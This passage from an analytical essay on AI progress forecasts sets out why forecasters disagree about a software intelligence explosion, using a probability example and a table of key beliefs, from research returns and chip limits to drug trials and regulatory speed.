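Forecasts are also hard to compare when people have different milestones in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes an AI that can take over AI research from one that can do all white-collar work, and both from any effect on the physical world. He thinks the first milestone is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. Someone could agree and still expect hospitals to change little by 2030.

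### Beliefs that separate the two sides

Small differences in several beliefs can add up to a large disagreement. Suppose a software explosion needs three things: improvements that feed on themselves, enough chips for experiments, and skills that carry over to new kinds of work. Someone who gives each an 80% chance and treats them as independent gets 51% for all three, while someone who gives each 60% gets 22%. These results are close to Kokotajlo's and Erdil's figures, although neither says he calculated his figure this way. The three are probably linked, which would raise both totals.

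In a pilot survey about an intelligence explosion, METR (2025) defined rapid acceleration as AI progress at more than three times its earlier rate. The table uses the same threshold for chips. The table's last two rows matter more for how soon AI changes medicine and manufacturing than for how quickly AI improves.

| Belief | Fast view | Slow view | What would shift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is r, the return to research effort, above 1? | Each software doubling comes sooner than the last | Ideas get harder to find faster than AI can make up for it | Doubling times after AI does nearly all the research, with the number of chips held fixed |
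| Can more research labour make up for a shortage of chips? | Better researchers learn more from fewer, smaller experiments | Once labour is plentiful, chips set the pace | Progress more than three times as fast at a company whose chip supply grows no faster than before |
| Does skill carry over to work that is hard to check? | General learning methods spread from mathematics and code to everything else | AI stays far better at tasks a computer can grade | Whether a model trained mainly on checkable tasks also gets better at choosing long research projects |
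| How much can design replace trial? | Good simulations remove most rounds of experiments | Reality keeps producing surprises that nobody simulated | The number of laboratory rounds per working molecular tool, and the share of AI-designed drugs that pass phase 2 |
| How fast do institutions move? | Competition and obvious benefits push regulators and companies to hurry | Approval, construction and retraining still take years | The time from a drug's first human trial to its approval, outside emergencies |

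AI companies could provide evidence on the first two rows within a year or so if they published how many chips and how much AI labour went into their research. Evidence on the last row will take longer. A drug approved in 2027 will usually have entered trials years earlier, so its timetable will show little about how regulators would handle a large number of better drugs arriving at once.
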